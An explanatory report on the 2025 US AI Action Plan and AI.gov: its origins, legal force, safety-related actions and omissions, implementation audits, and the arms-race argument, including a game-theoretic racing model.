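# America's AI Action Plan and AI.gov: federal AI commitments and their bearing on safety

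## Background: where the plan came from and what force it has

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the second Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The plan consists mostly of short instructions to federal agencies, under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 of them. The White House sorted them into three "pillars": faster AI innovation, more data centres and electricity to run AI, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security abroad. It also relaunched AI.gov to present the plan.

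The plan replaced an executive order that required the largest AI developers to report to the government. The plan itself imposes no legal duties, so most of its effect on safety, good or bad, depends on what agencies, the president and Congress did afterwards.

### The order it replaced

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds them within existing law, and a later president can revoke it. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of it directed agencies to write guidelines and carry out studies, but section 4.2 also led to requirements for companies. It invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. Biden used it to have the Commerce Secretary require regular reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use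 foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security.

The text in the Federal Register (2023) is fairly specific about what companies had to report:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are what a thief would need to copy it) and how they guarded them;
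- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Until government guidance on red-teaming existed, companies had to include any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to get biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. These limits held until the Commerce Secretary set others. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of the minimum size, running at its peak, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

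These requirements only obliged companies to provide information. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and section 4.2 did not require models to pass any test.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. People often confuse the two, as Trump himself did in a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), when he attributed the revocation to 14179.

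*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14179, makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda to match it.

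That review was necessary because revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. For example, Biden had told the White House science office to set up a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and the Wilson Center found that the framework still applied to federally funded life-science research in August 2026. The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked, and none of the plan's recommended actions restored it.

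### Who wrote the plan

Three of Trump's advisers signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, then special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who signed in his second job as national security adviser.

The main drafter was Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser who, as MeriTalk reported, joined OSTP in mid-April 2025 and left on August 11, less than three weeks after publication. According to Statecraft's interview with Ball, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, OSTP "held the pen", so it decided when agencies disagreed, and for most of the drafting Ball made those decisions. By late April the text was about three-quarters of the way to its final form. Ball spent most of the next two and a half months settling wording with some agencies and persuading the leaders of others.

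Ball sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it, with all the bullet points under them, so Commerce saw nearly everything and others saw a page or two. White House offices read the full text about a month ahead. The agencies got their parts at the very last minute, and Ball asked them to approve only those. He wanted to avoid leaks and a long fight over every sentence. No agency's leadership was surprised by its assignments, but most departments had little chance to object to how the parts fitted together, for example if a push for speed in one chapter conflicted with a security aim in another.

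Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* quotes Ball's later announcement that he would join OpenAI, a leading American AI developer, on July 6, 2026, to head a team that helps its leadership shape policy on frontier AI.

### What the public asked for

OSTP asked for public comment on February 6, 2025 (Mintz, 2025), and closed the consultation on March 15. It received over 10,000 comments, according to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025).

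The best breakdown of the comments comes from IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy. About 755 came from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations, and more than 9,000 from individuals. Nearly all the individuals were worried about copyright, specifically AI companies training models on other people's creative work. The plan doesn't address copyright. It also omits a federal privacy law and some kind of guardrail on high-risk uses of AI, both of which many organisations wanted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the plan doesn't mention immigration either, though many respondents, including Google, had stressed it as a source of AI talent.

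Organisations did get the worker training, additional data centres, stronger grid and continuing role for the government's standards agency that they had asked for. CSET thought the plan's early reception might have been warm because it took up so many of the prominent respondents' ideas. The White House also made a priority of ideological bias in AI answers, which the administration calls "woke AI", though hardly any organisation had done so.

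The organisations were split on safety. Some wanted innovation above all and others wanted stronger federal guardrails, though IAPP found that even commenters close to the administration saw some need for limits. The White House responded with research into how AI systems work and can be controlled, and with more testing, measures that IAPP called "slight nods".

Ball said that a small number of the consultation comments were extremely useful to him, especially specific ones about power for data centres, and that he had done most of his research before joining the government. The text was largely settled six weeks after the deadline for comments, so it seems fair to treat them as a source of ideas for the drafters rather than as votes.

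### What legal force the plan has

The plan is neither a statute nor an executive order. The law firm Latham & Watkins described its contents as recommendations for agencies to consider, which do not require agencies or companies to do anything. Ball, who worked on the plan, similarly called it a "should" document with no "shalls" in it. He had looked for steps that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. An agency that has the power and money for a step can take it on its own, and the president can order it to act if it is unwilling. If the power or money does not exist, Congress has to provide it.

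Trump signed three executive orders on the day of publication, and these do bind agencies:

- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* concerns ideological bias in the language models that agencies buy.
- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* is meant to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply.
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* created a Commerce Department programme for selling American AI abroad.

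In Ball's experience, the parts of executive orders that get carried out are the ones with deadlines. The export order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to set up the programme, but the plan's recommended actions usually name a lead agency and no deadline. Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan's actions within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, though they faced no legal consequences if they did not.

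The plan's remaining force is political pressure, which can be considerable. The president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries took part in the launch. Ball said that if an agency stalls, OSTP first tries to fix the problem with the agency, and then someone calls the White House chief of staff. He also saw agencies cite the plan to justify actions that were not in it. This pressure lasts only as long as senior White House officials continue to care about the plan.

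### One recommendation, from the page to an order

The plan's treatment of state AI laws is a good example, because the same idea went through every stage. One bullet point has the budget office work with agencies that award discretionary AI-related funding. The agencies should "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions" and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective.

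The plan's recommendation on federal grants to states did not change any grants when it was released on July 23, 2025. IAPP could not tell whether it would apply to any existing programme, and thought it might work mainly as a warning to state legislators. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to the Wilson Center, the order created a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration might challenge, and tied that review to federal grants. Agencies now had an instruction from the president rather than a suggestion from his advisers. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to sue over state AI laws.

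The order bound federal agencies, not the states, and a president cannot repeal a state law by signing an order. In March 2026 the administration therefore asked Congress for a national AI standard that would preempt, or override, some state laws.

Other recommended actions were not carried out. For example, the plan proposed a financial market in computing power so that academics and startups could buy it without long contracts. A year later, the Wilson Center found no such federal market.

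When Kratsios testified in January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) listed among its questions how Congress could support the plan and how OSTP was coordinating the agencies. Legislation would have the legal force that the plan lacks, and it would last longer than an executive order. Trump's data-centre order revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six months before, and a future president could revoke Trump's.

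### The agencies that have to act

OSTP coordinates the work, but it has a small staff (25 or 30 when Ball left, by his estimate) and controls no agency's budget. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office with real leverage, because it sets the rules for how agencies spend money and how they buy and use AI. The actions on repealing regulations and on state funding both went to OMB for that reason.

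Much of the technical work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its AI standards are voluntary. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of AI models, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The plan gives CAISI the lead on evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. CAISI is to test frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, for national security risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It is to test American models in partnership with their developers, but the plan gives it no power to make a company hand over a model.

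In October 2026 Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### AI's new official name

The name of that body comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that statutes and existing regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system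 that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, and so would seem to include a spam filter.

Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), but only Congress can put it into the statutes.

Usage is mixed for now. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some State and Energy Department pages used both terms. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would use the new term only for a model at or near the level the word normally implies.

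The term is confusing because AI developers and researchers normally use "superintelligence", usually one word, to mean a still hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Senator Bernie Sanders means something of that kind when he calls for a ban on superintelligence, but a federal agency that announces a "Super Intelligence" project may be referring to a chatbot.

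## What the plan contains, what AI.gov shows, and what has been delivered

The plan has 30 headings: 15 under innovation, eight under infrastructure and seven under diplomacy and security. Each heading has a short explanation followed by one to seven recommended actions. In the introduction, the White House set out three principles for the whole plan: American workers should gain from AI, AI systems should be free from ideological bias, and the government should prevent the misuse or theft of advanced technology and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The third principle is the closest the plan comes to a general statement about safety.

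### The 30 headings

Nine of the headings deal directly with safety, which here means preventing serious harm from AI misuse, AI failures or loss of human control over AI. They contain 26 of the 103 recommended actions. Several other headings affect safety less directly, and which ones to include is partly a matter of judgement.

| Pillar | Heading (shortened) | Actions | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
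| Innovation | Remove red tape and onerous regulation | 5 | Could weaken oversight |
| Innovation | Protect free speech and American values | 3 | None: concerns political bias |
| Innovation | Encourage open-source and open-weight AI | 5 | Could help both safety research and misuse |
| Innovation | Enable AI adoption | 4 | One action, on foreign frontier AI |
| Innovation | Empower American workers | 6 | None |
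| Innovation | Support next-generation manufacturing | 2 | None |
| Innovation | Invest in AI-enabled science | 4 | None stated |
| Innovation | Build world-class scientific datasets | 5 | None stated |
| Innovation | Advance the science of AI | 1 | Indirect: more capable AI |
| Innovation | Interpretability, control and robustness | 3 | **Direct** |
| Innovation | Build an AI evaluations ecosystem | 5 | **Direct** |
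| Innovation | Accelerate AI adoption in government | 6 | Depends on safeguards |
| Innovation | Drive AI adoption in the Defense Department | 5 | Depends on safeguards |
| Innovation | Protect commercial and government AI | 1 | **Direct** |
| Innovation | Combat synthetic media in the legal system | 3 | Limited: forged evidence |
| Infrastructure | Streamline permitting | 7 | One action, on foreign technology |
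| Infrastructure | Develop the electric grid | 4 | None |
| Infrastructure | Restore semiconductor manufacturing | 2 | None |
| Infrastructure | High-security data centres | 2 | **Direct** |
| Infrastructure | Train a workforce for AI infrastructure | 6 | None |
| Infrastructure | Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | 3 | **Direct** |
| Infrastructure | Secure-by-design AI | 2 | **Direct** |
| Infrastructure | Federal capacity for AI incident response | 3 | **Direct** |
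| Diplomacy and security | Export American AI | 1 | Indirect: wider use abroad |
| Diplomacy and security | Counter Chinese influence in international bodies | 1 | Indirect: international rules |
| Diplomacy and security | Enforce export controls on AI chips | 2 | Indirect: rivals' access to chips |
| Diplomacy and security | Close gaps in chipmaking export controls | 1 | Indirect: rivals' access to chips |
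| Diplomacy and security | Align protection measures globally | 4 | Indirect: rivals' access to chips |
| Diplomacy and security | Evaluate national security risks in frontier models | 4 | **Direct** |
| Diplomacy and security | Invest in biosecurity | 3 | **Direct** |

A few relevant actions appear under unexpected headings. The instruction to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects is under AI adoption. The instruction to publish a new national plan for AI research is under open models, although the White House wanted that research plan to prioritize understanding and controlling AI.

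### Why the counts differ

The White House (2025) counted "over 90" policy actions in its press release. ABC News repeated the figure the same day (Steakin, 2025, *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*), and GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* also repeated it. The round figure is hard to check but is compatible with the Wilson Center's count of 103.

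The figure of 103 is the number of bullet points in the plan: 58 under innovation, 29 under infrastructure and 16 under diplomacy and security. The bullet on building and updating AI evaluations related to national security appears in identical words under both frontier models and biosecurity, so there are 102 different actions.

Counts of 125 to 150 come from listing the plan's tasks agency by agency. Such a list would include the bullet on standards for high-security data centres several times, for example, because it names the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. Some bullets also contain more than one instruction. One has the Labor Department pay for retraining, help states identify workers who have lost jobs to AI, and explain how states can use an existing fund for workers still at risk.

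These differences matter when someone quotes a completion rate, because finishing one small task and building a national screening system each count as one action out of 103.

### How the wording sets the strength of an action

The verb at the start of a bullet point largely determines how much an agency has to do to carry it out. Only three of the 103 start with "require" or "mandate":

- Institutions with federal research funding would have to get synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers.
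- Federally funded researchers would have to disclose datasets that AI models use in their research, unless the data is proprietary or sensitive.
- Agencies would have to give employees access to frontier language models, and training in them, if their work could benefit.

None of the three imposes a duty on AI developers. The first is probably the strongest safety measure in the plan, and the White House wanted a way to enforce it rather than trusting suppliers and customers to vouch for themselves. But it works through conditions on federal research funding, so it would not cover a laboratory that takes no federal money.

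The action on chip location is much weaker. The Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council are to "explore" using location checks on advanced AI chips to make sure the chips are not in "countries of concern". They could carry out this action by writing a study, without requiring any chipmaker to change a product.

"Convene" falls in between. OSTP is to convene government and industry to develop a way for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Without such a system, a customer refused by one supplier can try the next. But OSTP can only arrange the meetings, and the suppliers have to agree to share.

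Other verbs make it hard to tell whether an agency has done anything, such as "prioritizing" the recruitment of leading AI researchers. It is much easier to check whether CAISI holds its meetings on evaluations "at least twice per year", which seems to be the only fixed schedule in the plan.

Strong wording hasn't guaranteed results, though. By late August 2026 the Wilson Center had found neither the enforcement mechanism for DNA screening nor the system for sharing information about customers. An action can also get its force from existing law rather than from its wording. Under the bullet on access to federal statistical data, OMB is to issue regulations that a 2018 law already requires.

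The firmest condition on AI developers concerns political bias. The White House wanted agencies to contract only with developers of large language models who ensure their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". There is no equivalent condition for safety, such as a rule that agencies buy only from developers who let the government test their models.

### What the plan leaves out

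The plan's 103 actions omit five measures that often come up in debates about AI safety. For some of these, the plan has a weaker measure on the same subject.

- **Compulsory testing.** CAISI's tests of American models are voluntary for the developers, and no company has to pass one before releasing a model. In the passage on open models, the White House wrote that the choice of whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".
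- **Reporting thresholds.** Biden's reporting rule has no replacement. The plan has agencies collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, but it has no corresponding action for finding out what American companies are building.
- **Duties to report incidents.** Agencies are to add AI to the playbooks and standards that response teams use, and to "encourage the responsible sharing" of information about AI vulnerabilities. A planned centre would help operators of critical infrastructure to exchange warnings. A company whose model causes harm has no duty to tell the government.
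- **Developer liability.** The only action on liability points the other way. It calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure that they do not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".
- **Loss of human control.** The plan never raises the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. It does call for research on "AI control systems" and on why models behave as they do, and that research could help. The reason the White House gave is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. "Alignment", the researchers' term for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, occurs only in other senses, for example when CAISI is to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

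The plan stays within agencies' existing powers, which explains some of this, since Congress would probably have to create any broad liability rule or any requirement to pass a test before release. That limit doesn't explain the absence of a reporting duty. Biden had required reporting under the Defense Production Act, and the plan cites the same law as a source of money for manufacturing, so leaving the duty out was a choice. Trump later returned to government testing, in an executive order in June 2026 and a voluntary accord with six companies that September.

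### Workers

Twelve actions concern workers. Six aim to help people adapt to AI, and six to train electricians, technicians and others to build and run data centres. The White House expected AI to complement people's work, not replace it, but some actions prepare for job losses. The Labor Department is to set up a research hub that plans for a range of possible effects on jobs, and to fund rapid retraining for people who lose work to AI. The Treasury is to clarify when employers can pay for AI training tax-free.

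The Wilson Center found that the Labor Department had published a framework for teaching AI literacy, opened an online portal for AI apprenticeships and announced about $50 million in grants for rapid retraining. It still wanted evidence that the grants were reaching workers. In October 2026, the Energy Department awarded about three times as much to 12 research projects in a single announcement.

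### AI-enabled science and the Genesis Mission

The plan's four actions on AI-enabled science rest on the view that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments. They call for automated laboratories that researchers can operate over the internet, long-term support for new kinds of research organisation, and the release of more data. According to the Wilson Center, the National Science Foundation has since announced a $400 million network of such laboratories, with $380 million from the foundation and the rest from philanthropy.

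The largest science programme, the Genesis Mission, isn't mentioned in the plan. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, four months after the plan was released. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The department is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models in a shared platform, and funding research on a list of national challenges. One part of that platform, the American Science Cloud, opened to 342 organisations in its first funding round, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

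The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) on the first year lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. The department also brought a supercomputer named Lux online in under a year. Its $293 million call for proposals in March 2026 received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Critics thought six weeks was too short and objected that the mission was using money cut from other research.

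The projects include a simulation of up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in 24 hours and an effort to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear plants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger awards, totaling $159 million, for work such as a virtual copy of an experimental fusion device. The department announced its first projects only in July 2026, so these numbers show how much research it has started but provide little evidence of whether science has become more productive.

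### Deepfake evidence

The plan's three actions on deepfakes (fake audio, video or photos made with AI) are about courts. NIST is to consider turning its programme for testing deepfake detectors into a formal guideline, with a voluntary benchmark. The Justice Department is to give agencies that decide legal cases guidance on adopting a deepfake standard, and to comment on any proposed changes to the federal rules of evidence.

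The model for that standard is draft Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party who objects that an item is a deepfake must first produce enough evidence to support such a finding. The side offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not genuine, a stricter test than courts normally apply for authenticity. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May shows that the committee had worked on deepfakes at six meetings in a row and had drafted the rule but not approved it.

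The Justice Department has commented on a different draft, Rule 707, which covers the reliability of AI-generated evidence presented without an expert witness. The year before, it had cast the only vote against that rule, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In May 2026 the committee revised Rule 707 instead of sending it forward, according to the chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule was necessary.

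The slow pace may be reasonable. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could cause problems for American courts, but few cases had come to light by mid-October, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

### AI.gov

AI.gov has changed with each administration's priorities. The first Trump White House launched it in March 2019 to promote its national AI initiative. In May 2021 the Biden administration relaunched it as the website of a new office coordinating federal AI research. The administration rebuilt it in October 2023, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and used it largely to recruit AI specialists into government. The July 2025 version presents Trump's action plan.

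On October 8, 2026, the AI.gov home page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, linked to the plan, education programmes and a "Presidential Challenge". Below these links were lists of executive orders, fact sheets, speeches and articles. All 13 executive orders were Trump's, two from his first term. The newest was the June 2026 order on advanced AI and security. The September order telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" was not listed, and Scribner (2026) noted in *Trump*, an Axios report published that day, that AI.gov still used "AI".

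The AI.gov home page has a button for seeing the plan "in action", but it leads to a page that mainly introduces the three pillars. When the White House's page was archived in January 2026, it listed the 30 headings without the actions under them, the agencies responsible or any sign of progress. Visitors to AI.gov can find out what Trump has ordered, but not what agencies did in response. Britain publishes a progress dashboard for its own AI plan.

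### What has been delivered

The most useful independent check is the audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. It went through all 103 actions and looked for public evidence of progress as of August 27, 2026. It sorted them as follows:

| Status | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

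"Completed" here means only that the administration has produced a public administrative output, such as a guidance document, a new programme or a task force. An agency can complete an action before anyone outside government notices a difference. Most of the evidence for the other categories is also administrative, such as requests for information, calls for proposals and site selections. The auditors found much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, brought infrastructure into operation or improved how they buy AI.

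The Wilson Center is fairly sympathetic to the plan. It calls the progress "significant" and blames the lack of finished infrastructure on how hard it has become to build in America. So the low number of completed actions probably doesn't reflect hostility to the plan. The method may understate what agencies have done, because an action with no public evidence may be finished, under way in secret, or not started.

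That uncertainty matters especially for safety, because close to half of the 26 actions that deal directly with it involve the military, intelligence agencies or other national security bodies, which keep much of their work secret. Public evidence on the rest is uneven. For example, CAISI has published several evaluations of AI models, but the audit found much less on biosecurity.

CSET (2025) also has a tracker of the plan, which lists the agency responsible for each provision, any supporting agencies and the type of action, but not whether the action has been completed. Its data was last updated on November 6, 2025. The tracker is useful for finding out whom to ask about an action, though it misdates the plan to July 31.

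The administration has mostly described its progress in terms of priorities and programmes. According to the Wilson Center's summary of his January 2026 testimony to the House Science Committee, Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities, none of which was safety: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The main programmes that GovCIO Media picked out after a year include the Genesis Mission, AI tools for civil servants and soldiers, faster permits and the export programme, but none devoted mainly to preventing harm from AI.

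The Wilson Center suggested that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 actions. The report would be more useful if it recorded results as well as documents, and if agencies with secret work at least told Congress which actions they had finished.

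## The plan's central argument: that the United States must win a race

The White House justified most of the plan's actions by arguing that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and has to win it. Parts of this argument are sound, but the White House never explained what would count as winning or what the United States should do with its lead, which are the two most important questions for safety.

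### The argument in steps

Vice President JD Vance made much of the case at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, five months before the plan came out. His speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and the plan's own text together give four steps:

1. The country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the most economic and military power. The plan doesn't define the word, but it seems to cover chips, data centres, models and everything people build with them.
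2. Regulation slows down the people building that ecosystem. Vance also suspected that safety rules mainly protect big companies, since the firms asking for them are often the ones already ahead.
3. The government should therefore clear away obstacles, such as AI rules, slow permits and a shortage of electricity, and get allies to use American technology.
4. It should deal with danger in other ways, mainly by testing the most capable models and by keeping advanced chips and stolen technology away from rivals.

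The fourth step includes a safety argument. The White House reasoned that, because American models are ahead, their risks are a "preview" of what adversaries will soon have, so the leading country sees new dangers first and has some time to prepare. Vance put much less weight on this. He told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and added only near the end of his speech that safety concerns still mattered.

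One can accept the first step and reject the third. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the plan, Anthropic agreed that America should lead but wanted developers to report publicly on their safety testing.

### What winning would mean

The White House compared AI to the space race, but the AI race has no event like the Moon landing to mark its end. In different passages of the plan, winning means having the most powerful systems, having the rest of the world build on American technology, or using AI more widely than anyone else.

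These aims can conflict. Shortly before the plan came out, the administration reversed itself and decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) pointed out that officials had defended the sales by arguing that Chinese companies should build on American technology, whereas the plan focuses mostly on having allies do so and on denying computing power to adversaries. The sales are much easier to defend if winning means gaining market share than if it means having better AI than China.

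By some measures, America had already won the race. An analysis by the think tank RAND, cited by Third World Network, found that American language models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. Those figures don't count people who download a model and run it themselves, and Chinese developers are more competitive there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that Trump himself called America "very very substantially" ahead.

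If Trump was right, America could probably accept some safety requirements that slow it down a little. If the lead is narrow, the case for hurrying is stronger, but so is the temptation to skip precautions. Because the race has no finish line, the government can always put off safety measures until after a victory it has no way to recognise.

### How long a lead lasts

The White House expected adversaries to have today's American capabilities "in the near future", so it can't have thought a technical lead would last long by itself. Rivals can also catch up by theft and smuggling. Peter Wildeford of IAPS, citing the Financial Times, said smugglers got more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China while the administration was writing the plan. His colleague Shaun Ee warned against investing enormous sums in AI only for China to steal or sabotage the results.

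A lead in the market could last longer. Once a country's hospitals and ministries run on American chips and software, switching to an equally good Chinese model is expensive. The White House had this in mind when it wrote of turning America's advantage into "an enduring global alliance". So the first step of the argument is more convincing about standards and sales than about military power, which depends more on who has the better systems at a given moment.

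### Whether regulation is what limits speed

Vance's evidence that rules slow companies down came mostly from Europe. He said that the EU's privacy law burdens small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some of them block European users instead. This is a fair criticism of badly designed rules, but it is weak evidence about American ones. Vance himself credited the country's "open regulatory environment" for its expected share of world AI spending in 2028, more than half of roughly $700 billion. If the environment was already that open, removing AI rules would not speed companies up much. The main federal duty on frontier developers, Biden's reporting requirement, had ended six months before the plan appeared.

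The plan's own text points to other limits:

- **Adoption.** The White House thought the main bottleneck was slow uptake by large organisations, not a lack of models. Among the causes it listed were complex regulation, distrust of AI and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Better safety standards would help with the last two.
- **Electricity.** American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, in the White House's account, while China has built out its grid.
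- **Permits.** Environmental rules make it "almost impossible" to build data centres and power plants fast enough. This is regulation, but it applies to construction. The government could speed up permits and still require developers to test their models.
- **People.** The plan is silent on immigration, which ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* called "pretty damning", since first-generation immigrants make up about three-quarters of the AI team that Meta had assembled at great expense.

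The second step is strongest when applied to state laws. Fifty different sets of rules could slow developers considerably, and Anthropic shares that worry. But it also argues that safety measures need not slow development much, citing its release of Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is one company's account of its own product, and it shows at most that some precautions cause little delay.

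### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Someone worried about AI could still support the race, because a developer that is well ahead has time to stop and check its work. But it can also use the lead to get further ahead. The White House didn't choose between these two uses of a lead, and the plan sets no level of capability at which anyone should slow down.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem, which Armstrong and colleagues published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. It works as follows:

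- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
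- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When it is small, cutting safety is the best way to get ahead. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

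If there are two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is, each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, or just *s* here, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. A team therefore benefits from cutting safety whenever *s* is above one half. Both teams end up with a safety level of one half, and the first AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, the general formula for the risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero once *μ* is at least *en*.

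If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is the gap between those capabilities divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3. Its rival could draw level only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain, and that is no better for the rival than losing. With a gap of 0.6, the leader could be twice as careful. The average gap between two such teams is one third, so the average risk is two thirds.

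The equations give these risks of disaster for a few cases:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, less rivalry (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

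The model's percentages come from made-up inputs and are not forecasts, but the direction of each effect is informative. Less rivalry always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, a larger field makes a highly capable team more likely to win, and such teams take fewer risks. Unexpectedly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. When teams already know their own capability, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk.

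The model gives the administration some support. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, and chip controls that hold rivals back would widen the lead. But the leader in the model uses its lead for precautions because it knows the odds of disaster and counts disaster as the worst outcome. A real leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated wouldn't have that reason. Pursuing "dominance" also seems likely to raise enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues wanted to reduce through trust between nations, shared technology and joint projects. And American companies race each other as well as China, so even with a decisive national lead, each company might feel only weeks ahead.

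The plan's order to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects is harder to judge. Oliver Guest of IAPS welcomed it because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers, and a government with more warning can plan better. The model doesn't include a government, so it can't account for that benefit.

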